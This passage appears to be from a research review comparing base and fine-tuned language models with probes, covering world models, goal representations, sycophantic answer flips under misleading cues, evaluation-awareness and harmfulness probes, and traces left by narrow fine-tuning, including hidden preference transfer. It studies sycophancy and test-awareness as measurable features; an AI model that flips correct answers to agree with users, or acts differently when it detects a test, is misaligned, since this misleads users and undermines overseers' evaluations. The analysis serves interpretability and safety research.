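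The small datasets can also go into a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Vafa and colleagues tried a reduced version of this in 2025 with three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the full orbit and 10 of 450 force values and asked for the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models had been trained extensively after pre-training, so the test provides little evidence about base models.

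### A leaning without any goals in the data

Vafa and colleagues also tested a much simpler world, in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays where it is. A step is legal unless it would take the agent off the end of the line, so the three middle positions allow exactly the same steps. The agent chooses at random among the legal steps, and the models learned to predict the next step from the steps so far.

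Pre-training raised the transformer's score for treating two sequences alike when they ended at the same position from 0.268 to 0.483, where 1 is perfect. But the transformer was worse at telling two positions apart when they allowed the same steps (0.626) than when they didn't (0.710). The other four architectures also had more trouble with positions that allowed the same steps, although pre-training improved both of their main scores.

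As in Othello, the models grouped positions partly by which tokens could come next. This world had no goals and the agent's steps were random, so the models can't have learned to favour whatever helps to reach a goal.

### Newton or Kepler, depending on the training set-up

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the poor result on orbits to how the coordinates were tokenised. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The vectors for these tokens started random, so the model had to learn from the data that neighbouring intervals are close together in space. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe that Liu and colleagues fitted to the released model's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, the model can't compute a force that depends on the square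 of the distance.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates instead. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the models would learn to cope with their own small errors. They varied how many past positions a model could see, and used linear probes to look for the gravitational force, as in Newton's account of orbits, and for the shape and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's.

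| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The models that could see more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so better prediction went with the Keplerian representation.

A planet's next position is roughly its current position, plus its last displacement, plus a correction proportional to the force. A model that sees only two positions has the first two terms and needs to compute only the third, which explains the two-position result. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. In both cases, the network represented what it needed to predict the next position from the positions it saw.

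Liu and colleagues used a simplified set of orbits and tested their models only with probes on hidden states. Their two-position model encodes the force, but it might still do badly on the inductive bias probe, which measures how well a model generalises when fine-tuned on a small new dataset.

### Training a model to predict the state as well as the moves

In *From Kepler to Newton*, the models had to predict positions and nothing else. Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, changed the objective itself. They trained transformers to solve Rubik's cubes of two sizes, 2×2×2 and 3×3×3. The input lists the colour of every square on the scrambled cube, followed by the moves so far. It never includes the state of the cube after those moves, so the model has to work that out if it needs it. The researchers compared three kinds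 of training:

- *Moves only*: the model learns to predict the next move of an optimal solution.
- *State first*: the model learns to predict the colour of every square after random moves, and then trains on optimal solutions.
- *Joint*: the model learns to predict the next optimal move and the colours at the same time.

The paper calls the first kind "standard fine-tuning", but these models start from random weights and have had no earlier training.

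Linear probes for the colour of each square were more accurate in the state-first and joint models than in the moves-only models, for both sizes of cube. The joint models trained on the same solutions as the moves-only models, so extra puzzles can't explain their advantage. The state-first models still had an advantage after training on moves, so this second stage didn't erase everything they had learned about the state. We can't tell how much it removed, because the comparison only includes models that had finished training on moves.

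Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the models used this information. They edited the hidden states to replace the colours of the current cube with those of a second cube. The second cube was equally far from solved but shared no good next moves with the first. An edit succeeded if the model then chose a good move for the second cube. Edits succeeded more often in the models that had learned to predict the state.

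Those models were also better at the task. Gupta and colleagues counted a cube as solved if the model needed at most three moves more than the optimal solution. They trained some models on half the data, some on all of it, and some on half followed by reinforcement learning on the other half. In the reinforcement learning, a model made eight attempts at each cube, and training made the successful attempts more likely. These are the results for the 3×3×3 cube:

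| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| State first | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Joint | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

In another experiment, the researchers varied the amount of state prediction before a short, fixed period of training on moves, which gave 41 models for each size of cube. On the 2×2×2 cube, probe accuracy was 0.39 with no state prediction and 0.75 after five passes through an eighth of the available state data. Guessing among six colours would give about 0.17. However, the model with no state prediction solved only 0.01% of cubes, so its probe accuracy doesn't show what a competent model trained only on moves would represent.

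Models with higher probe accuracy tended to gain more from reinforcement learning. The correlation was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the models with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. On the large cube, the average gain in the remaining groups ranged from 4.7 to 6.0 percentage points, so the practical difference was small.

The two stages also had to share a fixed amount of data. With the longest training, results were best when about an eighth of the data was used for state prediction. With a larger share, the models had too little training on moves.

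These experiments are evidence against a simple trade-off in which a model represents either the world or its goal. Representing more about the cube made the models better planners. The experiments also show that training on optimal plans alone can leave a model's representation of the world incomplete, even when a fuller one would help it plan.

### Goals that nobody labelled

Gupta and colleagues didn't probe for goals, and every cube has the same goal. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) studied a world where the goal varies and the model has to infer it from behaviour.

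They trained a six-layer transformer on records of an expert agent crossing a 7×7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares. The agent has to visit certain colours in a certain order. Each training task combines three subgoals, and each subgoal is one of four fixed pairs of colours. The records contain what the agent observes and how it moves, but no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. The training loss is

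L = −Σₜ [ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) + λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ)]

The first term rewards predicting the next move aₜ from the observations so far, and the second rewards predicting the next observation. The weight λ was small or zero in the grid world.

Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the model and trained linear probes to predict the agent's current subgoal from the hidden state at each step. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% from the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. The agent's first few steps towards a square often fit several subgoals, which makes the current one hard to identify early on. The probe gave more probability to the correct subgoal as the steps accumulated.

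The researchers repeated this on checkpoints saved between 16,000 and 256,000 training steps. In the last layer, probe accuracy fell after more than 100,000 steps. One likely reason is that the last layer needs to provide only the next move, so with enough training the network may stop representing the subgoal there. Someone who probed only the last layer would conclude that longer pre-training weakens the representation of goals, even though the subgoal can still be read a few layers earlier.

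Kobayashi and colleagues could also use the subgoals to control the model's behaviour. For each subgoal, they learned a small linear correction to the hidden state, using subgoal labels and leaving the model's weights frozen. When they switched these corrections on in the right order, the model had a high success rate on a task with twelve colours instead of six, in an order new to it. The corrections worked best in the middle of the network.

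Some training on predicting the next observation improved these results. With very little of it, some models failed to learn any usable subgoals, though the researchers suspect this is specific to their environment. As with the cube, learning about the world helped the models represent goals.

Kobayashi and colleagues also added a second network that learned to find the subgoals without labels. When the main model was frozen, this network switched from one correction to another at almost exactly the moments when the agent changed subgoal. When both networks were trained together, it usually switched once at the start and never again. In the grid world, both networks started from random weights in that comparison, so the subgoal structure had never formed. That result therefore isn't evidence that further training destroys a pre-trained representation of goals.

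### One world, seven tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, varied the task while keeping the world fixed as a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Each of the seven tasks required a geometric answer, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another. The training data contained only the answers and the cities' randomly assigned ID numbers, so the models never received coordinates.

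Park trained a separate six-layer transformer on each of seven tasks. Six of the seven learned their task, and linear probes could read the coordinates of cities from their hidden states. The arrangement of the cities in the hidden states varied greatly with the task. Training on distance produced thread-like structures, training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. The seventh task was to judge whether two line segments cross. A model trained only on this task could not learn it, but models learned it easily when Park combined it with any other task.

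The compass task led to readable coordinates even though it has only eight possible answers. Each city appears in questions with thousands of others, and the answers together contain a lot of information about where it is. Keeping a detailed position for each city is therefore useful for the task, although any single answer needs only a small part of it. Park read these positions at the tokens of the city's ID, before the model had to answer.

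Park compared whole networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same items. A value of 1 means that the arrangements match, apart from rotation and overall size. CKA was as low as 0.48 between models trained on one task each, but always above 0.84 between models trained on two tasks each, even when the two models had no task in common. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged its cities in a recognisable map of the world.

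Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distance, it could use them only for distance.

Distance also interfered when Park combined it with another task in the fine-tuning data. The model did worse with both tasks than with the more helpful one alone. When the fine-tuning data included distance, a probe trained on the original cities located the Atlantis cities with nearly ten times the error it had when distance was left out. A model that had the Atlantis cities in its pre-training data placed them as accurately as any others, so their location wasn't the cause. A wider model with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance.

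The distance task had also produced the most unusual arrangement when trained alone. Park suggests that fine-tuning on such a task stores the new cities in directions of the hidden state that the other tasks don't use. The evidence is a correlation that rests mainly on one task.

Still, it exposes a weakness in the inductive bias probe. The seven-task model had a clear internal map of the world, but fine-tuning on distance failed to add new cities to that map. A model can therefore represent the state of the world and still do badly on a test of how it learns, because gradient descent may change the weights in a way that bypasses the representation. A poor score is stronger evidence about how a model generalises after fine-tuning than about what its hidden states contain.

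### Whether goal focus needs fine-tuning

The grid-world transformer represented subgoals after a single stage of training, so goals can become readable without a second stage. But all of its training data came from an expert pursuing goals, so it learned by imitation, much like a model given SFT on plans, even though the researchers call this pre-training. Internet text also contains recipes, proofs and stories about people who want things, but they are mixed in with much else. The grid-world result makes it plausible that base models learn to represent goals from this text, but we can't infer from it how strongly they do.

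Models trained on the random steps of the agent on the line, which had no goals, still grouped positions partly by what could come next. This suggests that models prefer to represent information that helps with the next output. Such a preference looks like a focus on goals when the data consist of plans, and it can produce a representation of a force or an ellipse when the data consist of orbits, depending on the model's input. Li and colleagues' experiment with painted objects also suggests this preference, since their model represented colours once colours mattered to the next action.

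Training on varied tasks can lead a network to retain much more information about the world, as it did for the cities. Base models train on far more varied data than any planning dataset, so they might also represent a good deal about the boxes. But the city coordinates were readable at the tokens that name the cities, and Li and colleagues likewise found object locations in their fine-tuned model at the tokens that name the objects. A base model could have a full map at those tokens and carry only a little of it to the point where it makes a decision, even without fine-tuning.

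Li and colleagues measured both goal facts and world facts at the same token in the small network they trained from random weights. The orbit, cube, grid-world and city experiments did not do this. The small network carried the agent's location to the last token but hardly anything about the next object, which was much easier to recover from the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. Training on the task was therefore not enough to produce the goal focus seen in the larger models. Those models were both pre-trained and hundreds of times bigger, so we can't tell from this comparison whether pre-training or size made the difference.

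## Measuring the same feature in a base model and its fine-tuned version

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same size, architecture and pre-training, so any difference between their hidden states comes from fine-tuning. To compare them, researchers give both models the same tokens, record hidden states at the same layer, and measure the feature with the same method.

Researchers can train a new probe on each model to test whether each one carries a fact in readable form. To test whether both models store the fact in the same form, they can train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The unchanged probe may work because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. In two networks trained separately from random weights, the thousandth number in one hidden state is normally unrelated to the thousandth number in the other.

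Many of these studies treat a feature as a direction, which they calculate as the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting groups of prompts. The cosine of the angle between the base model's direction and the fine-tuned model's direction shows how much the direction changed. A cosine near 0 means the two directions are almost at right angles.

Giving both models identical tokens can produce differences that look like effects of fine-tuning but come from the input format. An instruct model is fine-tuned on conversations with special markers around each turn, while a base model is trained on ordinary text, so whichever format the researchers choose will suit one model better than the other.

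### Seven ways to sway an answer

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared base and instruct versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo-2. (This is a different group from the Gupta and colleagues who trained models on Rubik's cubes.) They studied how easily a misleading cue changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, is the best-known case. They used seven kinds of cue:

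- The user suggests a wrong answer.
- The prompt includes an irrelevant argument for a wrong answer.
- It includes a true but irrelevant fact that points towards a wrong answer.
- It includes worked examples with wrong answers.
- It includes worked examples in which a meaningless detail goes with a particular answer.
- It includes worked examples that encourage judging a decision by its outcome.
- It includes a faked earlier turn in which the model has already chosen a wrong answer.

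The model had to answer each question with a single letter, once with the cue and once without it. The researchers discarded questions that the model got wrong without the cue. For the remaining questions, they called it a flip if the model gave the cue's wrong answer when the cue was present, and resistance if it still answered correctly.

In the instruct models, the hidden state at the last token predicted which questions would flip. For each cue, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for resisted questions from the average for flipped ones. On a dataset they hadn't used to find it, the resulting direction had an average AUC between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Moving the hidden state along this direction, away from "flipped", restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of flipped cases. Moving it equally far in a random direction did so in under 5%, which suggests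 that the direction they found has some influence on the answer.

The base models behaved very differently:

| Model | Flips, base | Flips, instruct | Share flipped, base | Share flipped, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54% | 24% |

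The last two columns show flips as a share of all flipped and resisted cases. These shares are a fairer comparison than the counts because the base models answered far fewer questions correctly. Llama's base model had only a quarter as many usable cases as its instruct version. Even so, four of the five base models almost never flipped.

The format may account for part of this. The prompts were conversations, and both versions of each model received exactly the same tokens. Base models usually pick up patterns from worked examples, but when the examples had wrong answers, Llama's base model changed its answer on 2 questions and kept it on 775. It may not have processed them as examples.

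Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave the same Llama base model plain text to complete that asserted a wrong answer just before the model had to answer. The ten attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that carried the stated opinion most strongly in the instruct version included seven of the base model's top ten. Post-training more than doubled the effect of the instruct version's top ten heads but barely changed the heads that retrieve the answer.

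### Borrowing labels from the instruct model

A base model that never flips presents a problem for anyone who wants to probe it. The direction is the difference between flipped and resisted cases, and 11 flips spread over seven cues are too few to average. Gupta and colleagues solved this by taking the labels from the instruct model:

1. They ran the instruct model on every question and recorded whether it flipped or resisted.
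2. They gave the base model the same prompts and recorded its hidden states at the last token.
3. They sorted the base model's hidden states by what the instruct model had done, and subtracted the average for "resisted" from the average for "flipped".
4. They tested this direction on base hidden states from a dataset they had held out, and calculated the AUC.
5. They repeated the procedure with the cue removed from every prompt.
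6. They subtracted the AUC without the cue from the AUC with it.

The fifth step is needed because the flipped questions may be harder than the others. If a base model's hidden state indicates difficulty, a probe could predict the flips even if the cue had no effect on the base model. Without the cue, the probe can use only difficulty, so subtracting the result without the cue from the result with it leaves what the cue adds.

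In the four base models other than Qwen's, the direction added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the AUC, and for Mistral the result was indistinguishable from zero. In the instruct models, it beat a random direction by 0.20 to 0.31. The cosine similarity between the base and instruct directions was 0.04 to 0.10. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold and changes its direction.

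That ratio compares two different subtractions. The base figure has the effect of question difficulty removed. The instruct figure has only a random direction's score removed, so it still includes whatever difficulty contributes. The published AUCs allow a more even comparison, with every score measured from 0.50:

| Cue (average of four models) | Base, above chance | Instruct, above chance | Added by the cue in the base model |
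|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Five other cues | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

For the five other cues, the base models' hidden states contained almost nothing that predicted a flip. But when the user suggested an answer, the base models had well over half of the instruct models' signal, even though they hardly ever acted on it. (The seventh cue came from a single dataset, so the researchers couldn't hold one out.)

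Borrowed labels also test only whether the base model's hidden state predicts what the *instruct* model will do. A base model could represent that the user favours answer C without its hidden state predicting whether the instruct model would agree with the user. It could also be susceptible to cues on different questions from the instruct model.

### Qwen's unusual base model

This second possibility occurs in Qwen's base model. The model flipped in 54% of usable cases, more than twice the share for its instruct version. When the prompt contained a faked earlier answer, it flipped 2,091 times and resisted 118 times. Yet the borrowed-label test found no signal from the cue in this model, because the difference in AUC (−0.03) was indistinguishable from zero.

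Labels from the base model's own behaviour did yield a direction that affected its answers. Moving the hidden state along it restored 5.5% of the flipped answers, about seven times as many as a random direction did. The borrowed-label test had given a null result in this model, the only base model known to be highly susceptible. The other four base models rarely flipped their answers, which makes their low scores easier to believe, but low scores alone can't show that a base model has no such representation.

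Qwen's training data may explain its behaviour. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers report using earlier instruct models to filter and balance the pre-training text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of the synthetic text in it. A model trained on such text could pick up an instruct model's habits before any fine-tuning. Comparing finished checkpoints can't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why the base model would be more susceptible than the instruct one.

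Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found a second way in which Qwen's base models resemble instruct models. Xu compared prompts that asked for an analogy with prompts that asked for a technical explanation, and took the difference between their average hidden states as an "analogy direction". In seven matched pairs, Xu added this direction to the hidden states while each model answered a plain question. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the quality of the analogy, fluency, and whether they addressed the question. These are the ranges of the combined scores:

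| Family | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (three sizes) | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (one size) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5 (three sizes) | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 |

The base and instruct directions were nearly parallel in Qwen (cosines of 0.94 to 0.97) but not in Gemma (0.37 to 0.66). Xu attributes the difference to pre-training, which included no instruction data for Gemma 2 but had a late phase with SFT-quality examples for Qwen2.5.

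Xu's claim that the analogy direction exists in every base model is weaker than it sounds, because the two sets of prompts use different words and any model's average hidden states would differ between them. The low scores for Gemma's base models are also hard to interpret because, as Xu acknowledges, those models don't follow instructions under any condition. They would score badly even if the direction influenced their word choice. The near-identical directions in Qwen don't have this problem, since measuring them doesn't require the model to write anything.

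A model is therefore called a "base model" because of how its developer trained it, whatever the training text contained. A comparison that uses only Qwen2.5 may underestimate the effect of fine-tuning, because some of that effect may already be present in the base model.

### The change comes with supervised fine-tuning

Most instruct models have been through several kinds of post-training, so comparing one with its base model can't show which kind caused a difference. OLMo-2's developer released a checkpoint after each stage: pre-training, SFT, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on each checkpoint, using that checkpoint's own flips as labels.

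The share of known questions on which the model flipped rose from 5.3% before SFT to 57.7% after it. This share is lower than the one in the earlier table because its denominator includes questions where the cue led to a third answer. The direction's AUC was already 0.755 after SFT, compared with 0.759 in the final model, and the cosine between the SFT and final directions was 0.83. In this one model family, most of the change therefore happened during SFT.

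*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for a different feature. It trained probes to detect whether a prompt looks like a test, again at successive stages of OLMo models. The feature was already readable in the base model, but the probe's direction changed during SFT. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or angles of about 44° and 34°. After SFT, the direction barely moved, with cosines of at least 0.998 between the later stages.

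### A probe that works after the direction has turned

A probe can still work after a turn of 30° or 40°. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's instruct model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which here means SFT on 800,000 examples produced with its larger model R1. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning of their own, so they are a direct test of heavy SFT on a base model.

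The prompts came from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. For example, a safe request asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Each test used a type of prompt that was absent from the probe's training data.

| Base model | Distilled: turn | Distilled: change in AUC | Instruct: turn | Instruct: change in AUC |
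|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The direction turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC hardly changed. With only 450 prompts, Tsatsos can't rule out small losses in AUC. For the distilled Llama model, the interval extends to a loss of 0.034, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the eight test rounds shared most of their training prompts.

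Geometry explains part of the result. A linear probe's score is w · x + b, where x is the hidden state, w is the probe's list of weights and b is a constant, so only movement along w affects the score. If the gap between safe and harmful prompts turns by θ and nothing else changes, its component along w shrinks to cos θ of its former size. A 30° turn leaves 87% of it.

AUC falls even more slowly than that. Suppose the scores for safe and harmful prompts form two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d′ widths apart. Then

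AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model reached an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. A turn of 35.1° would reduce this to 1.71, and the AUC to about 0.886. The unchanged probe from the base model scored 0.897.

Fine-tuning also made harmful and safe requests slightly easier to separate. In all eight successors, a newly trained probe scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had scored on the base model. But the old probe captured slightly less of the separation, and these two effects nearly cancelled out, which left its AUC almost unchanged.

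Distillation turned unrelated directions by about as much as it turned the harmfulness direction. Tsatsos built 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". In these models, heavy SFT seems to turn directions in general by about 30°, so a turn of that size doesn't indicate that the training targeted the feature.

### How much of the probe's success had to survive

Both models are given the same prompts. A probe that works by detecting words can therefore keep working after fine-tuning as long as the model still represents those words, even if its more abstract representations have changed. This makes a text-only baseline as important for a transfer experiment as for an ordinary probe.

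On XSTest, the base models' probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. That margin, which depends on how the model processes the words, remained after fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for Tsatsos's second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark. AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 there, but Llama's probe had barely beaten the text-only classifier before fine-tuning, so there was little margin to remove.

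AUC also measures only the order of the scores. At their default cut-off, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. When applied to the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. The scores had shifted even though their order was preserved, so anyone using such a probe as a filter would need to set a new cut-off.

In an earlier run, Tsatsos also tested models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states hardly changed. For each prompt, the cosine between the states before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. This suggests that SFT on a large body of another model's writing changes hidden states much more than a modest amount of reinforcement learning does. But the two kinds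 of training also differed in length and data, and Tsatsos draws no general conclusion about reinforcement learning from models that changed so little.

### How hidden states can stay similar while their features change

The same kind of whole-vector comparison led to Chopra's puzzling result, in which hidden states stayed similar through SFT while the finer features that a sparse autoencoder finds in them changed much more. Chopra fine-tuned every weight of a small Gemma 3 model on four separate tasks and measured both similarities on 100 new examples of each task (13 for tool use). These are the results at layer 22 of 26:

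| Task | Training examples | Hidden states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

These numbers are compatible for several reasons. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. Hidden states also share a large component whatever the text, and a few of their coordinates have very large values. Both raise the cosine between almost any two hidden states. Tsatsos found that without rescaling the coordinates, the cosine between the harmfulness directions of one model pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were used, and therefore didn't interpret the unscaled figures.

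The sparse autoencoder removes much of the common component. Before computing any features, it subtracts a fixed vector b from the hidden state h:

z = JumpReLU_τ((h − b)W + c)

Here z is the list of features, and W and c are fixed numbers that the autoencoder learned earlier. JumpReLU keeps each feature that exceeds its own threshold τ and sets the rest to zero. The threshold can turn a small change into a large one. Suppose two features have the values 1.1 and 0.9 before fine-tuning and 0.9 and 1.1 after it. The cosine between the two pairs is 0.98. With a threshold of 1 for both features, the pairs become (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), and their cosine is 0.

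A lower similarity can therefore mean that fine-tuning changed something important in the hidden state, or that it pushed many features slightly across their thresholds. Randomly disturbing the hidden state by the same amount that fine-tuning changed it would help distinguish the two. If this lowered the features' similarity just as much, the 0.557 would reflect the thresholds more than SFT.

The autoencoder is also fixed. It was trained on the base model, so it may describe the fine-tuned model badly. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who applied autoencoders from base models to the matching chat models and found that the results varied between models. On Mistral 7B, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, almost as much as one trained on the chat model itself (99.01%). But on an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model,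 it reconstructed the chat model's hidden states poorly.

Chopra also found that features that respond to computer code were the largest group among those that changed at layer 22, for both the sentence task (40%) and the mathematics task (25%), although neither task involves programming. This is the kind of interference expected in theory when many facts share the same weights. But the percentages come from only 10 features for the sentence task and 20 for the mathematics task, and a language model sorted the features into groups based on short descriptions.

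Fine-tuning may mostly change a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that SFT mainly shifted a small subset of the features at one layer. If most features stay the same and a few change a lot, the hidden state as a whole can remain similar.

Both experiments started from instruct models, so their results show how a second round of fine-tuning affects features that the first round may have produced.

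### Most of the change is near the output

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared base models with their SFT checkpoints. It used Mistral 7B and four OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because most other developers release only instruct models that have had further kinds of training.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, base and SFT hidden states had nearly the same structure until layer 56. Their centred kernel alignment, the measure Park used to compare maps of cities, stayed above 0.98, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Fine-tuning moved the average hidden state by less than 1 unit through most of the network, but by more than 12 in the last few layers. Some of this late jump occurs because hidden states grow much larger near the output in both versions.

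The weights showed a similar pattern when the researchers fine-tuned the models on another dataset. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change in the attention weights rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. The paper suggests that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it travels back through the network. It also describes the top layers as the place where new information overwrites old, which a change in weights or geometry can't establish. Testing for overwriting requires probing for a fact to see whether it was readable before SFT and no longer is.

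When the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models, performance changed very little. On a test of general knowledge, replacing the first fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing the middle layers raised it by 0.003. These differences are too small to show that one part of the network matters more than another, but they suggest that the two models remain largely interchangeable.

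The boxes experiment could exaggerate the effect of fine-tuning on the model as a whole, because Li and colleagues took their hidden states six layers from the end, in or near the part of the network that SFT changes most. The layer-wise study could understate the effect, because its alignment scores use hidden states averaged over all the tokens in a text. A fact that vanished from the last token alone would hardly change those scores.

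### Narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant trace

The OLMo-2 checkpoints came from SFT on a wide range of instructions. Fine-tuning on one narrow subject has an additional effect, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as invented facts about baking, bad medical advice, or a game in which the model has to hide a word.

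They gave each fine-tuned model and its starting model 10,000 random passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the starting model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the passages. To interpret the average difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model convert a vector into words and, separately, added it to the model's hidden states while the model was writing.

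Both revealed the subject of the training. One model had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, which another model had generated in a way that passed on a preference for cats. Its average difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues gave such results to GPT-5 and let it send the models five prompts, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models. With 50 prompts but without the results, it did so for 39%.

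The original test started from chat models, so the researchers repeated it with true base models for five sets of invented facts in two model families. The difference now also included all the effects of chat training, but GPT-5 identified the subject about as well as before. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no such trace.

The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by encoding "baking" all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned hidden state that lay along the trace with the base model's values. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two.

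Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Even one passage of web text for every ten training examples reduced it substantially. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer identify the subject on average. Some models also learned the invented facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on box puzzles, so the models' hidden states probably contain a constant shift like this. The shift can't explain the rise in the goal–world gap, because it is the same for every puzzle and a probe can't use it to predict which object comes next. But it would lower the cosine similarity between hidden states before and after training, and would change the scores of any probe trained on the base model and reused on the fine-tuned one. Measures of overall change can therefore make narrow fine-tuning look more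 destructive than it is.

### Facts about the text and facts about the model's response

The features that survive fine-tuning best are mostly properties of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A base model needs to represent harmfulness to predict what comes next, because people respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. SFT rotated the direction that represents harmfulness, but a probe trained before SFT still worked to some extent. Whether a prompt looks like a test is a similar property, and fine-tuning also rotated a direction from which a probe can read it.

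Susceptibility to misleading cues is a property of how the model responds, and outside Qwen it came largely from fine-tuning. The exception was the user's explicit suggestion, which had a clear trace in the base models. This fits the same division between what the text states and how the model responds, because the suggestion is stated in the text and SFT mainly added the tendency to follow it.

A base model can also encode which software tool a request needs even when it rarely writes the tool's name, according to *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuning strengthened the connection between this existing representation and the output. In the instruct models, the directions for the tools aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly with the directions that raise the probability of the tools' names than they did in the base models.

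The division isn't perfect. Confidence is a property of the model's own response, but *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence directions from base models changed the stated confidence of the matching instruct models in all three families tested. Pre-training can evidently produce some features of this kind, and fine-tuning can leave them usable.

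In the boxes task, the contents of a distant crate are a fact about the text. The next object to grab is partly a fact about the response, since a model needs it only to carry out the plan. If the pattern holds, SFT should leave the crate's contents readable wherever the base model already computes them, and should greatly strengthen the representation of the next object at the last token. Li and colleagues found both facts in models that had already been chat-trained. None of these matched-pair studies probed the two kinds of fact together, so they can't show whether a base model already favours the next object.

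## Testing whether pre-trained mechanisms survive: pruning, patching and retraining

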